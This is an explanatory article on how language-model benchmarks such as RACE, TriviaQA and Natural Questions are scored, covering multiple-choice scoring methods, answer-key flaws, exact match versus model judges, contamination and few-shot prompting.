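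Division can also do harm because, when an option is very unlikely on its own, a small error in its probability can change the ratio a great deal. Qian and colleagues tested this correction on other benchmarks against dividing by length and using no correction. For models with 2 billion parameters, it separated scores from random guessing most clearly in 66% of comparisons. But it did best in only 18% of comparisons on whether scores rose steadily during training. For models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, it gave the clearest separation from random guessing in just 17% of comparisons.

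OpenAI scored RACE and two other datasets by dividing each answer's probability given the passage and question by its probability without them, because this gave better results on the development questions. For most other multiple-choice tests, it corrected for answer length instead. GPT-3's low RACE scores therefore don't come from a careless choice between these corrections.

The sample prompts also, unusually, include other questions about the same passage, with their correct answers, between the passage and the final question. If OpenAI used this layout in its zero-shot runs too, "zero-shot" meant only that there were no solved examples from other passages. The extra answers could also help the model understand the passage. In the potato prompt, for example, one answer explains that a child who hated four people had to carry four potatoes.

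### Reading off a letter

The alternative is to label the options with letters and compare only the probabilities of the letters, as in *PalmX 2025* (2025), a competition on knowledge of Arabic and Islamic culture. This removes the bias caused by differences in the options' length.

Showing the options has a bigger advantage for RACE. When the tester scores each option's text separately, the prompt doesn't include the alternatives. This matters little for the question about the potatoes, but choosing the best title requires comparing the options. "How to avoid holiday feasting" seems a reasonable title for an article about holidays and weight, but less so next to "How to avoid weight gain over holidays". The letter format is also closer to the original exam, where pupils saw all four options.

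The disadvantage is that the model has to connect its choice to a letter. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-3 gave "A" the highest probability whichever way round the options were. It also cites work in which the treatment of the space before the letter changed accuracy by up to 11% and altered the ranking of models. The paper's own results suggest that newer models are less sensitive to the space. When three Qwen3 models answered questions from 240 RACE-H passages, using short notes in place of the passages, adding a space before the letter left the choice unchanged in 96% to 98% of cases.

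Comparing only the probabilities of the permitted answers can also hide a complete misunderstanding of the task. Guo and colleagues showed a model a RACE-H question, including the instruction to reply with a letter, and then asked it to forecast how many of 100 readers would get the question right, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In 118 of 120 prompts, the smallest Qwen3 model's most probable next token was a letter, so it was about to answer the RACE question instead. Software that compares only the five numbers would still return a forecast, even though their combined probability was close to zero. The same thing could happen in an ordinary RACE test if a model is about to write "The answer is" and the tester looks only at the four letters. Guo and colleagues recommend adding up the probabilities of the permitted answers first, and treat a total below one half as a warning.

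Qian and colleagues found that, for models with 2 billion parameters, scoring by option text gave more informative, though not necessarily higher, scores during training in 76% of comparisons, and scoring by letter did so in 20%. For three larger models, the figures were 61% and 38%. They also tried a hybrid, which lists the options without letters and then compares the probabilities of their full texts. For the larger models, it did best on the Norwegian tests. The benchmarks did not include RACE, and three models are too few to show where letters become the better choice.

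Comparing option texts is still a normal way to score small base models. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used it in *Byte Language Models* to test models of 200 million to 3 billion parameters on 21 groups of questions. They label these results "RC", which in their paper stands for "ranked classification", not reading comprehension.

### Why did GPT-3 score 47% and Gopher 72%?

On RACE-H, GPT-3 scored 45.5% zero-shot and 46.8% few-shot, with solved examples in the prompt. The best fine-tuned system at the time scored 90.0%. On RACE-M, GPT-3 scored 58.4% zero-shot and 58.1% few-shot. The examples made little or no difference, since chance alone can move a score on RACE-H's 3,498 questions by about 1.7 points in either direction.

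In 2021, DeepMind's Gopher scored 71.6% on RACE-H and 75.1% on RACE-M, also few-shot. It had 280 billion parameters, 1.6 times as many as GPT-3. Size alone probably doesn't explain the 25-point gain over GPT-3 on RACE-H, because Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, scored only 47.9%. Gopher's developers credited a combination of scale and training data.

The prompt format is another possible cause. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced DeepMind's later model Chinchilla, states that GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG used a different prompt format on RACE, so their results are not comparable with those of Gopher and Chinchilla. DeepMind's published examples from another set of multiple-choice tasks list the options in the prompt. If its RACE prompts did too, Gopher, unlike GPT-3, could compare the options.

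The results of smaller versions of Gopher support this explanation. A version with 7.1 billion parameters scored 31.8% on RACE-M and 30.6% on RACE-H, not far above chance. A simple baseline program from Lai and colleagues, which slides a window along the passage and looks for the words of the question and each option, scored 37.3% and 30.4%. A language model with 7 billion parameters can surely extract more from a children's story than a word-matching program can. It probably couldn't handle the multiple-choice format, which fits what Qian and colleagues found for small models. If so, part of the improvement between 7 and 280 billion parameters comes from learning to handle that format.

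Chinchilla and Gopher can be compared more cleanly because both were tested with the same prompt format. Chinchilla had fewer parameters than Gopher, at 70 billion, but was trained on much more text. It scored 82.3% on RACE-H and 86.8% on RACE-M, 11 to 12 points higher than Gopher. The prompt format can't explain these gains. They probably reflect better reading, though a better grasp of the test format could also have contributed.

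It is unclear how much of the difference between GPT-3's and Gopher's RACE scores comes from the format. Scoring the same model in both formats would test this directly. Without that comparison, the scores don't justify concluding that reading ability improved sharply between 2020 and 2021, or that GPT-3 understood only about half of what it read.

Fine-tuned systems raise a similar problem. An ensemble (several models whose answers are combined) based on ALBERT scored 90.5% on RACE-H, though ALBERT had 223 million parameters, nearly 800 times fewer than GPT-3. Its success is partly explained by the fact that reading a supplied passage takes far less storage than remembering facts. But the model had also trained on RACE's own almost 88,000 questions, from which a model can learn the exam format and the question writers' habits as well as how to read. Gopher's developers thought that fine-tuning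 might improve comprehension, but that the dataset might also contain statistical patterns a model could exploit.

### How far can a model get without the passage?

The simplest way to look for such patterns is to hide the passages. Zyrianova and colleagues report a result from Berzak and colleagues (2020), who found that machines could guess the answers to 47% of RACE questions without the text. Random guessing would give 25%. If the 47% is an ordinary accuracy score, some of those answers were lucky. Suppose that the system could work out a share *x* of the answers from the question and options alone, and guessed the rest at random:

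x + (1 − x) × 0.25 = 0.47, so x ≈ 0.29.

On this estimate, the question and options give away the answer to roughly three questions in ten.

The Penny Black questions show two ways this can happen. One asks who had the idea of using stamps, and the options are the government, Sir Rowland Hill, Alice Brown and Tom. A model may have learned the answer in pretraining. Another asks what the high postage made people do. The options include "people never send each other letters", which is too extreme to be likely, and "people try their best to avoid paying it", which is moderate and correct. Someone used to multiple-choice exams would probably get it right without the story.

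GPT-3 scored 46.8% on RACE-H with the passages, almost the same as the 47% that other systems scored without them. Its score is too low to be good evidence of reading, though it doesn't prove that GPT-3 made no use of the passages. The systems that answered without passages had probably learned what correct options tend to look like by training on RACE, while GPT-3 had not been fine-tuned on it.

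Higher scores are better evidence of comprehension. If a model gets 90% with the passages and 47% without them, the passages must account for the other 43 points, which clever guessing can't explain. But the 47% comes from systems available in 2020. A current model knows more facts and may be better at spotting implausible options, so it might score well above 47% without the text. Anyone using a RACE score as evidence of comprehension should therefore test the same model with and without the passages.

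Even a model that uses the passage may not understand it. Zyrianova and colleagues found that in RACE-H, the text relevant to option A tends to be in the first 30% of the passage, and the text relevant to option D near the end. A model or a pupil could use this to narrow down where to look for each option.

### How many questions are flawed?

Zyrianova and colleagues analysed 3,424 RACE-H test questions and found only 200, less than 6%, free of any problem. Lai and colleagues considered 94.5% of questions valid, but the two studies used very different standards.

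Zyrianova and colleagues recorded every defect in the passage, the question or the options, including missing spaces and punctuation errors. For 63% of the questions, the only problems were in the passage. Even their "severe" category includes ordinary spelling and grammar mistakes. Such errors matter in an exam for language learners, who might copy them, but they seldom prevent a fluent reader or a large language model from finding the answer. When the researchers removed every question with a severe problem, 1,326 questions (39%) remained.

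Problems with the options are more serious for a benchmark. The most common problem was overlapping options, which affected 283 questions, about 8%. One RACE-H question, which OpenAI used in a sample prompt, is about how the writer of a passage on business conversation regards politics and religion. The correct option is "taboo", and one wrong option is "topics that can never be talked about". The writer advises against raising these subjects with business friends, so "never" is too strong. But "taboo" means nearly the same thing, so a good reader could choose either.

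Estimates of the share of unanswerable or ambiguous questions vary. Lai and colleagues found that 5.5% were invalid. Berzak and colleagues, as reported by Zyrianova and colleagues, found that human judges unanimously rejected 18% as having no unique correct answer. Requiring unanimity should have lowered that figure, so it is hard to dismiss. If 18% is right, a perfect reader who guessed at random on the rejected questions would score about 82% + 18% × 0.25 = 86.5%. Fine-tuned systems already scored above 90%. They may have learned how teachers resolve ambiguous questions, or the judges may have rejected questions that do have a best answer.

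RACE's defenders reasonably reply that these flaws come from using real exams. Questions written specially for machines tend to be more factual and easier to answer by matching words. The flaws also affect every model that takes the test, so they can't explain a gap as large as the one between 47% and 82%. They matter much more for small gaps between high scores, such as 91% and 93%, where the difference is smaller than even the lowest estimate of the share of bad questions.

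### Had the models seen the questions before?

RACE came from public websites, so its passages may be in a model's pretraining text. OpenAI checked this for GPT-3 by searching for 13-word sequences that appeared in both the test and the training data. It then compared few-shot scores on questions with and without overlaps.

| | Questions with overlap | Score with overlap | Score without overlap |
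|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-M | 366 of 1,436 | 53.0% | 60.4% |
| RACE-H | 1,580 of 3,498 | 47.0% | 46.7% |

Overlap affected 45% of the RACE-H questions, but it didn't help. On RACE-M, GPT-3 did worse on the overlapping questions, perhaps because they were harder. An overlap may mean only that the model had seen the passage, which the test supplies anyway. Having seen the question with its answer would help much more, but this method doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

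These results apply only to GPT-3. RACE has been freely available with its answers since 2017, so models trained later have had more opportunity to learn the answers. A larger model may also memorize more of its training data. Anyone testing a new model would have to repeat the check on that model's training data, preferably by searching for questions and answers rather than passages.

### RACE scores and the settings behind them

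The table lists the main results in percent. "Few-shot" means that the model saw solved examples but received no training on RACE.

| System | Setting | RACE-M | RACE-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | four options | 24.6 | 25.0 |
| Word-matching program (2017) | sliding window | 37.3 | 30.4 |
| Gated-Attention Reader, a neural network (2017) | trained on RACE | 43.7 | 44.2 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters (2020) | zero-shot, option text with division | 58.4 | 45.5 |
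| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters (2020) | few-shot, option text with division | 58.1 | 46.8 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG, 530 billion (2021) | few-shot, format differs from Gopher's | – | 47.9 |
| Gopher, 280 billion (2021) | few-shot, format differs from GPT-3's | 75.1 | 71.6 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion (2022) | few-shot, same format as Gopher | 86.8 | 82.3 |
| ALBERT ensemble (2020) | fine-tuned on RACE | 93.6 | 90.5 |
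| Crowdworkers | read the passages | 85.1 | 69.4 |
| Share of valid questions | not a test score | 95.4 | 94.2 |

Gopher beat the crowdworkers on RACE-H but not on RACE-M. Its scores on the two parts differed by 3.5 points, compared with almost 16 for the crowdworkers. This fits the suspicion that the crowdworkers stopped reading carefully when the passages got longer. Chinchilla beat the crowdworkers on both parts without training on RACE, and it scored well above the 47% that machines could reach by guessing in 2020.

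Some recent studies use RACE as source material rather than to rank models. *Rubrik's Cube* used RACE questions to collect explanations for people to judge. In the main experiment by Guo and colleagues, a model summarised each RACE-H passage in at most 32 words and then answered a question from the summary alone. Accuracy in such an experiment depends on what the summary preserves, so it doesn't belong in a table of RACE scores.

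## How are written answers marked, and how often is the marking wrong?

RACE is simple to mark once the tester knows which option a model picked. TriviaQA and NQ-Open require written answers, and a right answer can take many forms. The standard rule, exact match, accepts only the forms in the answer key, so it rejects many answers that a person would accept. When a model answers in full sentences, exact match can mark most of its right answers wrong.

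### From raw output to a score

A marking program takes the text that the model wrote and works through five steps:

1. Cut the text at a stopping point, usually the end of the line.
2. Change capital letters to lower case.
3. Remove punctuation, the articles "a", "an" and "the", and extra spaces.
4. Compare the result with every accepted answer, cleaned up in the same way.
5. Keep the best result.

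The stopping point matters because a base model keeps writing after it has answered, often adding another question. LM Evaluation Harness' *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting*, a guide to a program for running benchmarks, describes how this step can go wrong. If the tester puts the symbol for a line break in single quotation marks, the program looks for a backslash followed by the letter "n". It will probably never find one, so the model keeps writing and a right answer is marked wrong because of the extra text.

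The clean-up differs slightly between scripts. NAVER's *Official evaluation script for v1.1 of the SQuAD dataset* deletes punctuation, which turns "s-block" into "sblock". TensorFlow's *Official evaluation script for v1.0 of the TriviaQA dataset* (2024) replaces it with a space, which gives "s block". If the key has "s-block" and a model writes "s block", only the TriviaQA script accepts the answer. Both scripts also strip the "A" from "Vitamin A", so "vitamin" would count as a full match. Such cases are too rare to affect a score much.

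Exact match gives each answer 1 or 0. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. The formula is the one used for the Natural Questions annotators, but here it counts the words in a single answer:

precision = shared words / words in the model's answer

recall = shared words / words in the accepted answer

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the key has "Napoleonic Wars" and the model writes "Napoleonic", exact match gives 0. Precision is 1 because the model's only word is in the key, and recall is 0.5 because the model gave one of the key's two words. F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67. For each question, the program takes the highest F1 over all the accepted answers, then averages these scores over the questions.

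Partial credit is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. "April 15th" gets an F1 of 0.5 against "April 15", and so does "Henry VII" against "Henry VIII", a different king. Long answers score low even when they are right. If the answer key has "1995", the sentence "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" gets only 0.25, because six of the seven words left after the clean-up are not in the key.

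### How many answers does the key accept?

The same rule is much stricter on Natural Questions than on TriviaQA because Natural Questions has fewer accepted answers per question. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, counted an average of 13.7 accepted answers per question in TriviaQA and 1.2 in NQ-Open, the open version of Natural Questions. The NQ-Open test questions average 1.8.

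TriviaQA gets its long lists of accepted answers from Wikipedia, which records other names, or aliases, for the subject of each article. For a question about which element people with rickets lack, the accepted answers include "Calcium", "Ca(2+)", "Element 20" and even "H and K lines", a feature of calcium's light spectrum. The lists can also contain wrong answers. For a question about a Google messaging service launched in 2009, they include "Speed of a wave", apparently because a program linked the service, Google Wave, to the article on physical waves. Answers that aren't article titles may have no aliases. The only accepted answer to a question about the minimum working age in the 1833 Factory Act is "Nine years", so exact match rejects "9".

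Natural Questions accepts only the phrases that annotators marked on a Wikipedia page. If a model scores 60% on TriviaQA and 30% on NQ-Open, some of the gap comes from this narrower answer key, so the model doesn't necessarily know half as many of the NQ-Open answers.

### What happens when people mark the answers again?

Roberts and colleagues took 150 answers by T5 that exact match had rejected on Natural Questions and checked them by hand.

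| Verdict | Share | Question | Answer in the key | T5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 62.0% | What does the Ghost of Christmas Present sprinkle from his torch? | warmth | confetti |
| Right, but phrased differently | 13.3% | Who plays Red on *Orange Is the New Black*? | Kate Mulgrew | Katherine Kiernan Maria Mulgrew |
| Right, but missing from the key | 13.3% | Where does the US launch space shuttles from? | Florida | Kennedy LC39B |
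| Impossible to answer without a date or context | 11.3% | Who is Northern Ireland's secretary of state? | Karen Bradley | James Brokenshire |

So about 27% of the rejected answers were right. Roberts and colleagues used these shares to correct T5's score and dropped the questions that nobody could answer without more context. The result was 57.8%, compared with about 35% by exact match. The correction is easy to reproduce approximately. If exact match accepts 35.2% of answers, it rejects 64.8%. Of all the answers, 17.3% are then wrongly rejected and 7.3% belong to unanswerable questions:

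(35.2 + 17.3) / (100 − 7.3) ≈ 0.566, or 56.6%.

With only 150 answers checked, chance could move the corrected score by about five points in either direction. The correction can also only raise the score, because nobody checked the answers that exact match had accepted. A model that names John Fitch as the first person inducted into the National Inventors Hall of Fame is still marked correct, because the answer key contains the same error.

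A later study by Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, covered more systems. It collected answers from 12 systems to 301 NQ-Open questions. Two of the researchers marked every answer without knowing which system wrote it, and they could use a search engine. They disagreed on 13.6% of the answers, and a third person decided those cases.

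The table shows the results for some of the systems, in percent. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, answered from memory, while the other three systems searched Wikipedia. The second-to-last column gives the scores when InstructGPT marked the answers.

| System | Exact match | InstructGPT as judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6 | 77.1 | 71.4 |
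| InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9 | 67.8 | 75.8 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 55.1 | 58.8 |
| FiD-KD | 50.8 | 70.4 | 73.1 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 68.4 | 73.1 |

Exact match marked more than four fifths of zero-shot InstructGPT's correct answers as wrong. The model tended to write long statements with extra information, which almost never exactly match a short phrase in the answer key. In the few-shot test, the prompt included solved examples in the expected format, and exact match recognized more of the model's answers. DPR's score rose only 13 points under human marking because DPR copies its answers from Wikipedia, as the annotators did.

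Human marking changed the order of the systems too. Both versions of InstructGPT came last under exact match, but under human marking the few-shot version came first and the zero-shot version was level with one of the best search systems. The few-shot version's lead of 2.7 points over the next best is too small to be reliable with 301 questions, but its rise from near the bottom is not due to chance.

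In total, people accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected. About half had the same meaning as an answer in the key, such as "B. R. Ambedkar" for "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar". Another 21% answered questions with many possible answers, like a request for an example of a government monopoly. In 15%, the answer and the key differed in level of detail, as with "1960" and "July 4, 1960" for when the American flag got its fiftieth star. Most of the rest came from ambiguous questions or mistakes in the key, such as listing the K'iche' as the largest ethnic group in Mexico.

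### Accepting any output that contains the answer

A simple remedy is to mark any output correct if it contains an accepted answer. The sentence about Michael Jordan would then get full marks. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* used this rule for its 500 TriviaQA questions. The prompt asked for the answer alone, but models could write up to 400 tokens and were not penalized for extra words.

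The rule also accepts wrong answers. A model that names three candidates is marked right if one of them is correct, and so is a model that writes "it wasn't Thomas Edison" when the answer is Edison. If the rule matches letters rather than whole words, "Indiana" is marked right when the answer is "India". The rule still rejects right answers that are worded differently from the key. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) gives the example of a model that wrote "September 8, 2010" for a video game's release date, which the key gave as "8 September 2010".

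Even so, marking by containment seems to be good enough for ranking models on TriviaQA. In *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), people marked nine models' answers to 400 questions. Containment put the models in almost the same order as the people did, with a rank correlation of 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. The models ranged from Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4 Turbo, so many of the gaps in ability were probably large, and models of similar ability would be harder to rank correctly.

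Some researchers also accept near matches in spelling. Noever and McKee (2026) did this in *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge*, where they tested a model on 529,939 clues from the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. They call the model's score of 67.0% a conservative lower bound and estimate that using a model as judge would add another 3% to 5%. But a rule that allows small spelling differences would probably also accept "Henry VII" for "Henry VIII", so the true score could in principle be below 67.0%.

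### Asking another model to mark

The other common remedy is to give a second model the question, the accepted answers and the candidate's answer, and ask whether the candidate's answer is correct. A model judge can recognize correct answers that use a full name, reorder a date or appear inside a sentence. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025), which covers reading tests, found that even its weakest judge's verdicts had a correlation of 0.653 with human verdicts, while the highest correlation for F1 was 0.451.

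The share of answers on which a judge and a person agree can be misleading. If a model gets 90% of its answers right, a judge that accepts everything agrees with a careful person 90% of the time. Thakur and colleagues therefore prefer Scott's π, which corrects for chance:

π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, the person accepts 90% of answers and the judge accepts all of them, an average of 95%. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so π is (0.90 − 0.905) / 0.095 ≈ −0.05. A value this close to zero correctly indicates that the judge is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

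On TriviaQA, human markers agreed with the majority verdict of three human markers at a π of 0.96. The best model judges, GPT-4 Turbo and two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, reached 0.87 or 0.88, and the scores they gave differed from human scores by up to 5 points. Other judges agreed with people on more than 90% of answers but gave scores more than 10 points away from human scores.

Most of the judges were too lenient when they were unsure. Thakur and colleagues describe each judge with two numbers: the share of answers that it marks properly, *c*, and the share of the remainder that it simply accepts, *a*. A model's score is then

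judged score = c × true score + (1 − c) × a.

The estimates for Llama-2 70B are *c* = 0.66 and *a* = 0.99, which turn a true score of 50% into about 67%. For GPT-4 Turbo, they are *c* = 0.87 and *a* = 0.69, which turn 50% into 52% and 90% into 87%. On this simple model, a judge can overstate the scores of weak models and understate those of strong ones, making the scores look closer than they are.

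Thakur and colleagues also found that GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge, rejected 98% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were too vague. Their example of a vague answer is one that lists "Edward" and "Mary" instead of "Edward VI" and "Mary I" in response to a question about the five Tudor monarchs. Many people would accept that answer, so some of the disagreement is about how strict to be. Strictness doesn't explain other errors. Llama-2 70B accepted a significant number of answers that consisted only of "Yes" or "Sure", and many judges sometimes rejected an answer copied word for word from the answer key.

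Long answers are especially hard to mark correctly. In the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, people scored InstructGPT's few-shot answers higher than its zero-shot answers, but when InstructGPT was the judge, the zero-shot answers scored nine points higher. People rejected 86 of the zero-shot answers, 47 of them for unsupported claims. InstructGPT accepted 30 of those 47, while GPT-4, a stronger model, accepted only 9.

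More recent judges do fairly well. In *ListQA* (2026), a test whose answers are lists, a judge agreed with people on 92.8% of 3,313 list items and was slightly too strict overall. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) compared several marking methods with human verdicts on TriviaQA and AmbigQA. On Llama 3.1 8B's answers to TriviaQA, exact match was among the worst methods and GPT-5.4 mini was among the best. But a crude rule that accepts any answer whose words overlap even slightly with the key was also among the best, so a model judge isn't always worth the cost. *CLEV* (2025) points out that exact match has an advantage too, since people nearly always agree with it when it accepts an answer.

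Researchers often use automatic marking without having a person mark a sample to check it. Ilia and Aziz reviewed 67 papers on measuring how confident models are in their answers. Of the 61 that used automatic marking, only 14 compared it with human marking. A small sample can be enough, since Ilia and Aziz could tell good automatic judges from bad ones with 100 human-marked answers for each combination of model and dataset.

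### When the key is out of date

Even a judge that applies the answer key perfectly will reject a correct answer if the key is out of date. For example, one key lists Karen Bradley and James Brokenshire as secretary of state for Northern Ireland. Both have since left the post, so a model's answer is marked wrong if it names the current secretary.

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured how often benchmark answers are out of date. They used a language model to find questions whose answers can change, then searched the web in July 2025 for the current answers.

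| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions examined | 11,313 | 7,830 |
| Answer can change over time | 2.22% | 10.19% |
| Of these, key outdated by July 2025 | 37.05% | 24.19% |
| Outdated share of all questions | 0.8% | 2.5% |

The last row is the product of the two rows above it. Outdated answer keys can therefore lower a model's score by less than one point on TriviaQA and about two and a half points on Natural Questions. The figure may differ for NQ-Open because it keeps only the questions with short answers.

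More up-to-date models lose more marks to outdated answer keys. GPT-4o mini was marked wrong for giving the current answer on 24% of the time-sensitive Natural Questions items, compared with less than 10% for a small Llama model. These rates are rough, partly because about one in ten of the answers found on the web was wrong. They also imply that GPT-4o mini gave the current answer to almost every question with an outdated key, which seems unlikely because it did so for only 37% of all the time-sensitive questions.

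Supplying the original passage probably hides the problem of outdated answers. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions with passages, Jiang and colleagues found that models moved back towards the outdated answers when given the old text, which a model answering from memory doesn't have.

### Which scores can be compared?

Two scores are comparable only if they come from the same questions. Roberts and colleagues' best T5 model scored 51.9% on TriviaQA's unfiltered development questions and 61.6% on the official Wikipedia test questions. A reader who didn't know that both scores came from the same model could mistake the difference for a large improvement between models.

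The marking must match too, and a shared name doesn't guarantee that it does. *NanoKnow* calls its rule "exact match" but describes it as checking whether an accepted answer appears in the output, which most researchers would call containment. On the Natural Questions items whose answers were in the training text, one model scored 25.0% by this rule and 28.3% when a language model judged the answers. Another model, given a supporting passage, scored 51.6% by the rule and 49.2% with the judge, so no fixed correction converts one score into the other.

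A fair comparison by string matching needs the same stopping point, clean-up and list of accepted answers for both models. A comparison by a model judge needs the same judge, instructions and key. Both models should also have had the same instructions about how briefly to answer, because exact match penalizes wordy answers even when they are correct. When a paper leaves these details out, the best solution is to re-mark both models' saved answers with one method.

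## What changes between zero-shot and few-shot testing?

Unlike a zero-shot prompt, a few-shot prompt includes solved examples before the question. The model's parameters are the same in both cases. With 64 examples, GPT-3's score doubled on Natural Questions but rose by only about a tenth on TriviaQA. Most of the evidence suggests that examples mainly show a model how to phrase its answers. They can also help it recall facts it has stored, although reasoning before answering seems to help recall more.

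### One question, two prompts

One search in Natural Questions asks who played Tess in *Touched by an Angel*, an American television series. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, print the prompt format that they used for it with GPT-3:

```
Q: Who played tess on touched by an angel?  A:
```

GPT-3's answer is the text it generates after "A:". Only the letters "Q" and "A" indicate that an answer should come next.

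A three-shot prompt adds three solved questions. With training questions that Lewis and colleagues list from Natural Questions, it could look like this, except that each answer would start on a new line:

```
Q: who does max voice in a goofy movie?  A: Jason Marsden
Q: where are cone cells located in the eye?  A: retina
Q: most goals scored by a premier league player?  A: Alan Shearer
Q: who played tess on touched by an angel?  A:
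```

The examples contain nothing about the series, so the name still has to come from GPT-3's parameters. They do show that an answer is only a name or a word or two.

For each test question, Brown and colleagues drew examples at random from the training questions. GPT-3 can read 2,048 tokens at once, which typically leaves room for 10 to 100 examples. More examples usually helped, but not always, so where a benchmark had separate development and test questions, they tried a few different numbers of examples on the development questions and used the best one for the test. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), which introduced Gopher, includes a comparison that lists GPT-3 as having 64 examples on TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

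Brown and colleagues call this in-context learning, but the model stores nothing. The examples are extra text that affects its predictions:

zero-shot: P(answer | question)

few-shot: P(answer | example 1, …, example 64, question)

The model uses the same parameters to compute an answer's probability with or without examples in the prompt, and those parameters remain unchanged for the next question. Brown and colleagues leave open whether a model learns anything new from the examples or only recognizes a pattern from pretraining.

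### Why did one score double and the other barely move?

The table shows closed-book scores in percent.

| Model | Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Five-shot | 64-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | – | 71.2 |
| GPT-3 | Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | – | 29.9 |
| Gopher | Natural Questions | 10.1 | 20.1 | 24.5 | 28.2 |
| Gopher, 7.1-billion version | TriviaQA | 19.9 | 31.1 | 33.9 | 36.1 |
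| Gopher, 7.1-billion version | Natural Questions | 6.1 | 10.8 | 13.4 | 16.5 |

Of GPT-3's three TriviaQA scores, only the 71.2% comes from the official test server, which uses the Wikipedia test questions. The other two come from development questions. T5's TriviaQA score differed by almost ten points between two sets of questions, so GPT-3's final 3.2-point gain, to 71.2%, may partly reflect the change of questions.

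The contrast between the two tests is also smaller when measured by errors. Examples reduced GPT-3's share of wrong answers from 35.7% to 28.8% on TriviaQA and from 85.4% to 70.1% on Natural Questions, a drop of a little under a fifth in each case. The similarity may be a coincidence, but it shows that a score of about 15% can double when the model makes less than a fifth fewer errors.

TriviaQA scores can change a lot too. Adding examples raised the 7.1-billion-parameter Gopher model's score from 19.9% to 36.1%, so examples can help with quiz questions. GPT-3 may have needed them less.

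Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions in Natural Questions, or the style of their answers, differ from GPT-3's pretraining data, and that the few-shot examples help the model adapt. They also point out that many of the questions require very fine details from Wikipedia. That could explain the low scores, but not why they rise with examples, because randomly chosen examples don't supply the missing details.

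### Do examples teach the form of the answer?

If examples mainly teach the model what form an answer should take, they should help most where the answer key is strict. Natural Questions has far fewer accepted answers per question than TriviaQA. For the question about Tess, Brown and colleagues print an answer that includes the actress's birth name, her dates of birth and death, and her stage name, Della Reese. Exact-match scoring would reject "Della Reese" unless the full key also has a shorter form.

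Even with examples in the prompt, the form of Gopher's answers was a problem. Rae and colleagues report that Gopher tended to add extra information and that many of its correct answers earned no credit. One question asks how long one precession of the earth's axis takes. Gopher answered "25,700 years", while the answer key has "26,000 years" and "approximately 26,000 years". Another asks for the uses of forests, and Gopher listed wood, paper, furniture and medicines. The key has phrases such as "a source of lumber" and "purifying water", which nobody could be expected to reproduce. Examples can stop a model from writing a paragraph, but they don't show which of several good answers an annotator happened to choose.

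Kamalloo and colleagues marked InstructGPT's answers both by exact match and by hand. Adding examples to the prompt raised the exact-match score by 21 points but the human-marked score by only 4, so most of the apparent gain came from a change in the form of the answers.

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* suggests why this affects Natural Questions more. It scored zero-shot answers from GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, using exact match and a more lenient rule. Under the lenient rule, a second model extracts a single answer from the output, and that answer counts as correct if it contains an accepted answer.

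| | Exact match | Lenient rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5% | 60.1% | 23.6 |
| Natural Questions | 6.0% | 30.7% | 24.7 |

Exact match lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score by about the same number of points on both tests, but this was two fifths of its lenient score on TriviaQA and four fifths on Natural Questions. Correcting the form of the answers would therefore raise the Natural Questions score by a much larger factor than the TriviaQA score. GPT-3's scores changed in a similar way, but this doesn't prove that the cause was the same, because GPT-OSS-20B is a much later model with different training.

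Multiple-choice tests provide an extreme case. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) tested a Qwen3 model on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most sensible continuation of a text. When the model had to answer with a letter, it scored 25.9% without examples, about what guessing among four options would give. It scored 82.2% with one example and 84.8% with ten. A single example can't teach that much common sense. When the tester instead compared the probabilities of the full option texts, the model scored about 71% with or without an example, so it already had most of the ability. On RACE, GPT-3 didn't have to write out its answers, so it couldn't phrase them badly, and examples made almost no difference to its score.

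*Knowing but Not Saying* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can stop giving answers in the expected format after fine-tuning, and that examples in the prompt can restore it. The base model Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on multiple-choice medical questions, with answers that gave both the correct option and an explanation. Its exact-match score on TriviaQA fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, but this drop overstates how much the model forgot. Among 300 answers that had been right before fine-tuning and were wrong afterward, 77.3% were in the wrong format or too long. Putting four examples in the prompt recovered 90% of the 300.

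Chen and colleagues chose only questions that the original model had answered correctly, so the 90% doesn't apply to facts that a model never produced. It shows how much a few examples can restore without changing the model's parameters. Since 90% is more than 77.3%, the examples also fixed some answers with other faults. Some of these were acceptable answers that exact match had rejected, but others may have been facts that the model had trouble recalling.

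### Can examples help a model reach a fact?

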